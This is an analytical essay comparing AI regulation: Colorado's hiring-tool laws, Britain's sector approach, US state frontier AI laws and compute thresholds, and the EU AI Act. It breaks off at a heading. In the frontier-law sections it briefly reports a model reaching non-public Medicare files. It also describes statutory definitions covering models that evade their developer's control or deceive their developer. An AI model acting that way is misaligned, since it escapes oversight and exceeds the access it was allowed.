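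The vendor, which the act called the developer, had to take reasonable care to protect applicants from foreseeable discrimination. It had to tell the supermarket in writing what the tool was for, what kinds of data it had been trained on, how the vendor had tested it for bias, and how staff should monitor it. The vendor also had to publish a summary on its website. If it learned that the tool had probably discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the state attorney general and every customer it knew of.

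The supermarket had its own duty of care and much more paperwork. It needed a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of a recognised standard, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's. Each year, and within 90 days of any substantial change to the tool, it had to complete an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, its data, the risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it. It also had to carry out a separate yearly review to check that the tool wasn't discriminating in practice. An employer with fewer than fifty staff could skip the programme and the assessment under certain conditions, including that it hadn't trained the tool on its own data.

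An applicant would have learned about the tool before the decision. If the supermarket then rejected her, it had to give her the main reasons, explain how much the score had contributed, and name the kinds and sources of data behind it. She could correct mistakes in her data and appeal, to a human if technically feasible. She could not sue under the act, because only the attorney general could enforce it.

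None of this applied to the company that trained the underlying language model, unless it also built hiring tools. The first draft considered by the Colorado General Assembly would have required developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation, including a copyright policy, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

These duties suit the harm well. The supermarket knows which applicants it rejected, the vendor knows how it built the tool, and the applicant knows whether her recorded job history is wrong. Testing the language model alone would have revealed very little of this.

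### What Colorado kept

The 2024 act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and Workforce Bulletin quotes him urging lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the legislature moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026, and the law was challenged in federal court. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The table compares what the two acts require for the hiring tool.

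| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Vendor and supermarket | No separate duty, though ordinary discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management programme | Supermarket | None |
| Impact assessment | Supermarket, every year | None |
| Information from vendor to supermarket | Detailed, including tests for bias | Uses, kinds of training data, known limits and instructions |
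| Notice before the decision | Direct to the applicant where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after a rejection | Main reasons, and the tool's contribution | The decision and the tool's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes, on request |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |

Colorado's attorney general must now give a company 60 days to fix a violation before going to court, if a fix is possible and the company hasn't broken the law knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement expires in 2030. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* gives the maximum penalty as $20,000 per violation. The new act divides liability in discrimination cases according to fault, and it protects a vendor whose customer used the tool for something the vendor never intended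 or sold it for.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, at a time when the Trump administration was trying to override state AI laws and the EU was delaying parts of its own. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) more favorably describes legislators as shifting their attention from the technology to its results. But the 2024 act already focused on consequential decisions. The larger change is that Colorado dropped most of what a company had to do before anyone was harmed, while keeping most of what it owes a person afterwards.

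Even the lighter version is in dispute. The state published draft rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the act, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the start date.

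Nobody has had to comply with Colorado's heavy duties on high-risk uses, so there is no evidence from the state on whether they reduce discrimination. Colorado's experience suggests that such duties are no easier to pass and keep than duties on models. A rule about hiring gives every large employer in the state a reason to object, so it has more potential opponents than a rule that affects only a handful of frontier developers.

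### Britain's sector regulators

Britain chose to regulate uses without writing tiers into law. In a March 2023 white paper, the government gave existing regulators five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions, and asked them to apply these in their own fields. It proposed no AI statute or AI regulator. Each existing regulator would judge how risky a use was. The medicines regulator would deal with software that reads scans, the financial regulator with credit scoring, and the data protection regulator with personal data in any sector.

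Regulating by use takes advantage of the expertise regulators already have. A medicines regulator knows how to check whether a diagnostic product misses tumours, while a new AI agency would have to learn. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* supports this reasoning by observing that copyright law and weapons control each have their own specialists, doctrines and tolerance for risk, which a single AI framework could displace.

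But this approach leaves gaps where no regulator is responsible. Nobody in Britain supervises recruitment the way the financial regulator supervises banks. A rejected applicant can complain about the handling of her data or bring a discrimination claim to a tribunal, but no official is likely to examine the hiring tool before a supermarket buys it. The general-purpose model underlying the tool falls into a similar gap, since it affects every sector but no sector's regulator is responsible for it. In its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, the government acknowledged this problem and accepted that developers of the most capable general-purpose systems might eventually need binding duties.

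### The user outside every tier

These schemes don't cover someone who wants a weapon or sexual images of children. Under both Colorado acts, a chatbot is regulated only if it plays a part in a consequential decision about a person. The 2024 act specifically excluded other chatbots whose terms of use forbade harmful content. A man who asks a chatbot how to culture a pathogen isn't making such a decision, so his question creates no duty under either act for him or for the company that runs the chatbot. British sector regulators would have the same difficulty, because private use at home doesn't fall within any sector.

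A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee argued that some of the more extreme risks "irreducibly, come from the model" (openparliament.ca). The witness compared regulating the uses of a system like ChatGPT one by one to playing whac-a-mole. Adding "weapons" to the forbidden tier wouldn't help much, because making them is already illegal and people who try to make them don't fill in impact assessments.

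Supporters of use-based rules have several replies. Perault points to criminal law, which applies to everyone regardless of tier. Police can also intervene earlier than critics tend to assume, because they can arrest people for attempts and conspiracies, and in many countries for merely possessing abuse images. But the police have to find out first, which is hard when someone is working alone with a downloaded model. Hackers often work from countries that won't extradite them, and a conviction after a successful pathogen attack would not undo the harm.

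Governments can also enforce rules about uses through the companies that wrongdoers depend on. "Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use", a February 2026 essay in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, proposes doing this through app stores, cloud services and payment systems. This could work well against a business. Anyone selling an app that makes abuse images needs customers to find it and pay for it, and a government can pressure the app store and the card company even when the seller is abroad. The approach would not stop a person who runs freely available model weights on his own computer.

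There is a better reply for biological weapons. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* recommends that regulators look at the whole "risk chain", the sequence of steps from a harmful intention to actual harm. With a pathogen, a person must turn an idea into a genetic sequence, then make, grow, test and spread the live organism. A chatbot helps most with the early steps. The later ones need materials, equipment and skill, and governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, license researchers and enforce laboratory security. These controls work whether or not the person used a model, and whichever model it was.

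The paper then describes how AI might weaken the controls. A model could merge several steps into one, find a route through materials that nobody monitors, or make the work quicker and cheaper. In 2025 the paper concluded that the physical obstacles were probably still intact. Koonin was less comfortable a year later, warning that AI can help design new sequences that screening databases might not recognise. He still recommends international screening of DNA orders as one of the few agreements that countries might keep. Controls on materials offer almost no protection against hacking or the production of abuse images, because neither requires a laboratory.

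That leaves limits on hazardous functions, which would bar AI systems from offering certain functions or restrict them to approved people. Koonin suggests targeted prohibitions on systems designed to develop biological or chemical agents autonomously. The 2025 paper criticizes technical rules but leaves open the option of requiring image generators to filter out sexual deepfakes of real people. Both proposals would restrict the man in the bedroom, at least while he uses a service that somebody else controls.

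Such a limit is still a use-based rule if it forbids a company to sell a product built for designing toxins, because the law puts that product's purpose in the forbidden tier. But a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model to make sure that the model refuses to design toxins is a model-level rule with narrow content. The developer owes that duty before anyone has chosen a use, even for a copy that will only ever sort email. Calling the content a "use" doesn't change who has to do the work or when. The paper more or less concedes this, since it classifies filters as technical regulation and defends them as a last resort.

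Under this approach, technical rules are a last resort and must meet three conditions. Rules about conduct must be impractical for the risk. The harm must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. The benefits of the technical rule must exceed its costs, including those to harmless users. Sexual images of children meet the second condition most easily, because the model's output is itself the harm. Whether weapons meet it depends on how much a model adds to what a person could get from a library and a search engine, and on whether the controls further along the chain still work.

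## The case for binding only the most capable models or the largest developers

A more capable model probably adds more to what a person could already get from a library and a search engine. If only a handful of models can give serious help with a pathogen or a large cyber attack, a legislature can write strict rules for those models and leave email providers, supermarkets and most start-ups alone. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms at the frontier, where a system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. Such a firm can easily afford a month of testing by outside specialists, but the expense might ruin a company of sixty people.

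This approach works only if severe misuse requires abilities that few models have and the law can identify those models, preferably before their release. To identify them, legislators have relied mostly on training compute, a choice critics have attacked almost from the start.

### From a proposal to a veto

Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, including co-authors at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made the early case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They argued that such models are hard to control because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably stop people misusing a model once it is in use, and the abilities spread when companies publish model weights or thieves steal them. They recommended safety standards,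 requirements that frontier developers register and report, and an authority with power to enforce the standards, possibly through licences.

That definition depends on what a model could do, which nobody knows before training it. A statute needs something easier to measure, and California's SB 1047 used a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. The bill targeted "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes that caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found models above 10^26 operations especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most of the bill's supporters treated the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

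According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics feared that a fixed threshold might come to cover routine development while missing smaller models that reached worrying abilities through more efficient training. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a similar concern when he vetoed the bill in September 2024, writing that a rule for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. His first objection supports a broader rule and his second supports a use-based one, so the veto did little to settle which approach California should prefer.

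Newsom then convened a working group. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani, Scott Singer and colleagues set out principles for legislators without arguing for or against any bill. By then, state legislators had moved from liability towards transparency, and the next California bill, SB 53, followed that course.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have enacted closely similar frontier AI laws. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as directly harmonised with California's law. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests that the states deliberately coordinated, with California contributing the transparency rules, New York an oversight office and Illinois an audit.

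All three use the same two tests. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates, so a small laboratory owned by a large company can still meet the revenue test.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, with details such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report serious incidents and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The California and Illinois laws, but not New York's, also forbid it to punish safety staff who report dangers. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they test for dangerous abilities, decide whether to release a model, protect its weights and manage the risks of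 using it inside the company. When they release a model, they must summarise the results of their risk assessments.

The main differences are in the table.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025, then rewritten | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
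| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit of large developers | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
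| Responsible body | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, summarises the three laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. That summary fits California's statute best. New York also forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the office's costs. This resembles a licence, but the statute lists no grounds for the office to refuse a statement, and the penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

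Both AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also limit their million-dollar penalties to large frontier developers. A start-up with $2 billion from investors but $50 million in revenue could train a frontier model and owe the basic duties without facing those penalties.

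### What counts as a catastrophe

The three states define catastrophic risk in the same words. A frontier model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyber attack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
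- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition of catastrophic risk in these statutes excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form outside a general-purpose model. A model that repeats a chemistry textbook, for example, doesn't create such a risk. The legislators therefore wrote the argument about rare capability into the law.

The definition covers hacking narrowly. If a criminal directs an attack on a hospital and asks a chatbot for advice at every step, the attack seems to fall outside the second category because it has meaningful human oversight. If he instead gives an AI agent the hospital's address and leaves it to work unsupervised, the attack falls inside, provided that the damage is large enough. The definition doesn't mention sexual images of children, which small models can also produce.

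The threshold for reporting is equally high. A "critical safety incident" requires death, bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The OpenAI model that reached non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026 apparently met none of these conditions. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, but OpenAI would probably not have had to report a similar breach there at all. The Australian government's planned duty of quick notification could be much broader, depending on how it defines an incident.

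### Narrow, but not very strict

Supporters of a narrow rule argue that the law can demand a lot because it affects so few firms. The states have kept the rules narrow but have so far demanded fairly little. Each large developer writes its own framework, and the main penalty is for breaking it. A company that promises outside tests of every model can be penalized for skipping one, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to keep the framework vague. New York tries to counter this by requiring developers to describe their methods "in detail", a phrase that California's statute lacks.

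The penalties are also small for these companies. A large frontier developer has, by definition, annual revenue above $500 million, so California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Publicity may matter more, as may the possibility that someone else will cite a false statement in a lawsuit.

Illinois's audit is the strongest requirement in the three laws. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that from 2028, an outside auditor with no financial interest in the developer must check every year whether the developer has met the framework requirements. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed let auditors see unredacted material, but it also let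 the developer make them read it on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Because the audit tests compliance with the framework, a company that follows a weak one could pass.

New York's legislature had earlier passed a similar audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that the requirement disappeared during months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence. Technology companies also lobbied against the Illinois bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

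Light rules are a reasonable start because they can produce evidence for later laws, which is how *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so California lets them design their own precautions, makes them disclose what they did, and gives public bodies some means of checking. Writing detailed rules now might entrench bad ones, but waiting to legislate might leave people exposed. The paper also argues that California will have to strengthen its evaluation of models and ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. It seems right about incident information, given how much can go wrong before an incident becomes reportable.

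Federal law may replace the state laws. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law and then override the states (Khan, 2026). Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had their own draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Act the best federal frontier framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it would displace so many state AI laws. In October, the White House and several leading companies published a joint commitment on frontier AI, which Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes as voluntary and a step towards self-regulation.

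### How to estimate training compute

A rough estimate of a language model's training compute requires only the number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text.

When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to the error in its prediction, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four operations. That gives six operations for each parameter and each token:

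training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta's technical report gives the same figure, which is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations but only 38 per cent of the American states' threshold of 10^26. The model therefore falls outside all three state laws, although Meta's revenue is far above $500 million. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the states' threshold. The hypothetical company of sixty people could reach its 3 × 10^24 operations by training a model with 33 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens.

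For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula should count only the parameters in use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token. Using the smaller number, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for training on 14.8 trillion tokens. An official who used the larger number would overestimate the compute eighteenfold and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold. The formula also leaves out much of the compute used in reinforcement learning, where a model generates many attempts at a problem and is rewarded for the good ones.

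### Does compute still track danger?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defends thresholds as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, not as a way to determine which precautions a developer must take. More compute has generally produced more capable models. A developer can estimate how much compute a model will use before training begins, outsiders can check the estimate against the chips a company bought or rented, and a high threshold exempts anyone without a great deal of money. Tests for dangerous capabilities have none of these advantages, because they can only be run after a model has been trained.

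SB 53 follows much of this reasoning. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on all three, though it has other faults. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

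Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, criticized compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, that smaller models often outperform larger ones, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. She concluded that governments had chosen their thresholds with little scientific support. She suggested thresholds that adjust to current models, and measures of risk that combine compute with other information.

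Later developments have mostly favoured Hooker on the facts, for three separate reasons.

Developers need less compute over time to reach a given level of performance. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute required had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At the central rate, an ability that first takes 10^26 operations takes 10^25 about 27 months later. DeepSeek-V3 suggests that such a drop is plausible. It used less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, and did better on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek used to compare them.

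Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger model's answers, makes this easier still. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its reasoning model R1, to retrain several smaller open models, and one with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on a number of tests. The state laws count the compute used for a model's original training run and later modifications, but they don't seem to count the compute another developer used to train the teacher model. They also define a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute, so a company that downloads a frontier model and adapts it with little compute doesn't become one.

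Ball and Ramakrishnan emphasise the shift towards run-time compute. Shortly before the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers and does better on many tasks when it reasons for longer. A model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning instead of a 500-token answer uses roughly a hundred times as much computing on the question, but its training compute, and therefore its legal status, stays the same. The smaller o1-mini was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, yet it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Developers can also run dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel, and nobody has shown that using less compute to train each one makes the group safer than one large model.

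Even measuring training compute is getting harder. Developers once spent about 99 per cent of it on the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text. By 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 per cent and expected the share to grow. The three state laws include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, but they don't mention the compute used to generate artificial training data or to repeat work after a run crashes. If two states treated these differently, the same model could be above the threshold in one and below it in the other, and a developer near the threshold would have good reason to choose the more convenient method.

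A compute threshold is still useful because the largest training runs seem a reasonable place to look for abilities that no model had before. It is much worse at finding the second or tenth model with the same ability. California's legislators largely acknowledged this in SB 53, where they found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state might then need more legislation. On this view, a frontier law gives early warning of new abilities, and the public benefits only if somebody prepares before other models gain them.

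### Binding the company instead

California requires large developers to have a framework for their frontier models but not for their smaller ones. A company could test its flagship model thoroughly and need no framework for a cheaper model that is nearly as good at finding software flaws. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid this by attaching the duties to the company rather than to particular models.

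They also argue that some of the worst risks don't come from any particular model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might quietly abolish the committee meant to stop a dangerous release. Two models that are tolerable separately might be dangerous together, for instance if one is a skilled agent with no knowledge of pathogens and the other is a weak model trained on unpublished pathogen data. All of these risks would be hard to address with a rule about the properties of each model.

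Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI services resemble financial products more than drugs, because developers keep changing them and attackers keep finding new ways to trick them. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a financial product can go bad overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the bank, so regulators supervise the bank.

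Their sample trigger of $1 billion counts what a developer spent in the previous calendar year or plans to spend in the current one. They offer several variations:

- a different dollar amount;
- spending on computing alone;
- either kind of spending, or both together;
- a hybrid in which training one model with 10^26 operations, or at a cost of $100 million in computing, brings the whole company under supervision.

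They also considered triggers based on dangerous abilities but rejected them for now. If finding a dangerous ability brought a company under regulation, the company would have a reason not to look for one.

A company-based rule also removes the need to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain their models, so a duty to report on each new one invites arguments about which updates qualify. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found and on the tests and precautions it had used, with an extra report before any decision likely to increase the danger substantially.

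One objection is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. But courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and with so few firms at the frontier, such a split would be easy to notice. A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities might spread to firms and individuals who spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that "we do not have any very good answer" if that happens. They suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient, and they worry that strict controls on owning capable models would threaten personal liberty and might not work.

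A company-based trigger covers a large developer's smaller models, but not a dangerous model from a small developer. The three state laws are already partly company-based, because they combine compute with revenue and cover security, governance and internal use. Extending them to every model a large frontier developer makes would be a modest amendment with most of the benefit of a company-based trigger.

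### A regulator in search of work

Dean Ball had been more hostile to special rules for frontier AI a year earlier. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, which he wrote for Hyperdimensional while SB 1047 was pending, he worried less about the bill's text than about what its regulator would do after ten or twenty years. An early version of the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive safety certificates from developers.

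Ball asks the reader to imagine working in the division when no catastrophe has occurred. Many parents start teaching their children at home with AI, schools close, and the teachers' unions complain to legislators. The division has no authority over education, but it regulates the models the parents use, employs the state's only experts on them, and depends on the same legislators for its budget. An official re-examines the developer's safety certificate and decides the assurances are inadequate. A subpoena follows, then perhaps a lawsuit, and the legislature rewards the division with wider powers.

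Ball's scenario is speculative, but the temptation it describes is familiar. Later amendments removed the division from SB 1047, and the laws that states have since passed give officials less discretion. All three define catastrophic risk narrowly enough to clearly exclude a dispute about homeschooling. New York comes closest to Ball's scenario because its office can add reporting requirements by regulation, though they must serve safety and transparency.

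Ball's earlier criticism still partly applies to his later proposal. A body that supervises OpenAI as a company would face the same unions and legislators, and it would have more of the company's affairs to investigate. Addressing this would require tight limits on the regulator's powers, which the 2025 paper leaves open. One reader of the 2024 essay replied, reasonably, that if no regulator exists when a scandal breaks, politicians will write a new law in a panic, and it will probably be broader. Ball has since moved to OpenAI, according to Ziosi and colleagues, whose report he helped to advise before the move.

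### Britain's promise

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 British election proposed a company-based frontier rule, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won, and the new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July, but by August 2026 it still had not delivered the regulation.

It had kept its predecessor's policy. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie quotes Baroness Lloyd of Effra defending a "context-based approach" in which existing regulators deal with AI at the point of use. Britain also has the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and advises the government. AISI depends on the companies' cooperation. It can warn the developer and ministers about a serious problem, but it can't make the developer fix it.

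Ritchie, who co-wrote a book chapter on British AI regulation and supports Labour, wants a separate regulator for the largest models, in addition to the rules on uses. Car law similarly has some rules for drivers and others for seatbelts. Most frontier companies have already signed principles in Seoul agreeing to identify risks, test models before release and tell governments how they did it. Ritchie's proposal would largely make those promises enforceable. He also argues that it would reduce paperwork, because a government that wants models to resist attempts to get round their safeguards could ask a few developers once, instead of asking thousands of businesses that bought the technology and can't change it.

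The narrow proposal would cover some of the harms he lists better than others. Helping with biological weapons may well require a frontier model, but smaller models can have sexual conversations with children, so a regulator confined to the largest models would miss most of the chatbots capable of this.

Some people in Britain fear that companies would stop confiding in AISI if a regulator could use what they said against them. Ritchie takes this seriously and would keep AISI and the regulator separate, with strict limits on what they share, as he says financial regulators learned to do decades ago. He is at least as worried that cooperation will fade without any law. A company that learns of a danger from AISI may become easier to sue for negligence, so it may prefer not to ask AISI as its models grow more dangerous.

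It is harder to say what Britain could do about companies based in the United States and China. When Anthropic judged its Mythos model too good at hacking for general release, it chose which organisations would get early access, and British ministers had no formal say. Later, Ritchie recounts, the US government stopped non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable model after its release, and Britain could do nothing. A British regulator would not have changed the American decision, but Ritchie claims that the power to refuse a model would give Britain something to bargain with.

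Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, objects to the emphasis on frontier developers. She argues that AI is already used throughout the economy, that managing its risks in each industry matters as much as managing the models, and that developers can't be expected to manage those risks alone. Ritchie would agree with most of that, since he wants to keep the sector regulators. They differ over whether those regulators can cope with dangers that originate in the model, and for the worst cases Ritchie has the stronger argument. A hospital regulator can stop hospitals from using an unreliable diagnostic tool, but it cannot make an American laboratory test whether its next model can help someone design a virus.

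Britain has limited leverage in those cases. If a model helped somebody abroad to start a pandemic, banning the model in Britain would not keep the virus out, whereas banning a chatbot that talks to children about sex would protect British children even if the United States took no action. Ritchie responds that domestic rules would strengthen Britain's position in negotiating international ones, which is plausible but depends on other governments wanting to negotiate.

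## The European Union's combination of model rules and use rules

Ritchie wants Britain to be able to refuse a model. The EU has had that power since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission began to enforce the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The rest of the Act regulates uses. In principle the combination leaves few gaps, since the Act has rules for every general-purpose model and every use it lists as risky. But most of the duties on models are paperwork, and a developer has to test whether its model can help with weapons or hacking only if the model is in the top tier.

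### How models got their own chapter

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by intended purpose and had no rules for general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the national governments, agreed on its amendments in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The amendments would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers could put to high-risk uses. In June 2023 the Parliament went further and voted to make developers of "foundation models", its term for much the same thing, identify and reduce foreseeable risks before release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024) explains that legislators wrote a separate chapter for general-purpose models because their risk depends on context, so they couldn't be put in any one existing category.

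Companies had opposed this from early on. In a 2022 white paper for EU officials, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. After the Parliament's vote, more than 150 executives, including some from Renault and Siemens, signed an open letter warning that the draft would damage Europe's competitiveness.

The most serious opposition came from governments. In November 2023, when the negotiations were nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy argued in an informal paper that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology. They proposed that developers publish "model cards" describing what their models could do, and follow codes of conduct that would carry no sanctions at first. DigitalEurope, a trade association, and national industry groups backed them and asked that the rules for models be limited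 to transparency duties. France and Germany also had commercial reasons for their position, because France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha were hoping to compete with American developers.

The three governments made the standard argument for regulating uses, which has a standard weakness. Their only protection against a user who wants a weapon was a code that a developer could break without penalty. On 9 December 2023, negotiators agreed on light duties for most models and stricter duties for the most capable ones. Companies can still use codes to show that they comply with the law, but the Commission can now fine those that break it.

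### The rules for uses

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, such as social scoring and reading employees' emotions at work. None concerns weapons or hacking. The ninth, which is new, concerns sexual images.

The next level, high risk, covers safety components in regulated products, such as surgical robots, and systems used for purposes on the Act's list, such as sorting CVs. The vendor must manage the system's risks, check its training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and show that the system is accurate and secure. A vendor whose tool is on the list can argue that it poses no significant risk, but must then write down its reasons, register the tool and show regulators the assessment if they ask. Some deployers must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they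 start using a system. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft form for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

The third level imposes transparency duties. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), chatbots must tell people that they are talking to an AI, and companies must label deepfakes and put machine-readable marks in AI-generated images, video and audio. Everything else, including the spam filter, falls into the bottom level, which has almost no duties.

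The table compares these levels with the two for models. The fines come from Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* and the dates from the amended Act. Each maximum fine is normally the higher of the two figures.

| Level | Who owes the duties | In force from | Maximum fine (share of worldwide turnover) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Vendors and deployers | 2 February 2025, or 2 December 2026 for the ban on sexual images | €35 million or 7% |
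| High-risk uses | Vendors and deployers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency | Vendors and deployers | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| All general-purpose models | Developers | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Models with systemic risk | Developers | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |

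For a small vendor or deployer, the Act caps the fine at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. The European Commission's *Article 101* page, which covers fines for model developers, has no such rule. The hypothetical company of sixty people could therefore face a fine of up to €15 million for neglecting its model duties, even if that exceeded its annual turnover. This is unlikely, because the Commission must keep fines proportionate. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

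### What every developer owes

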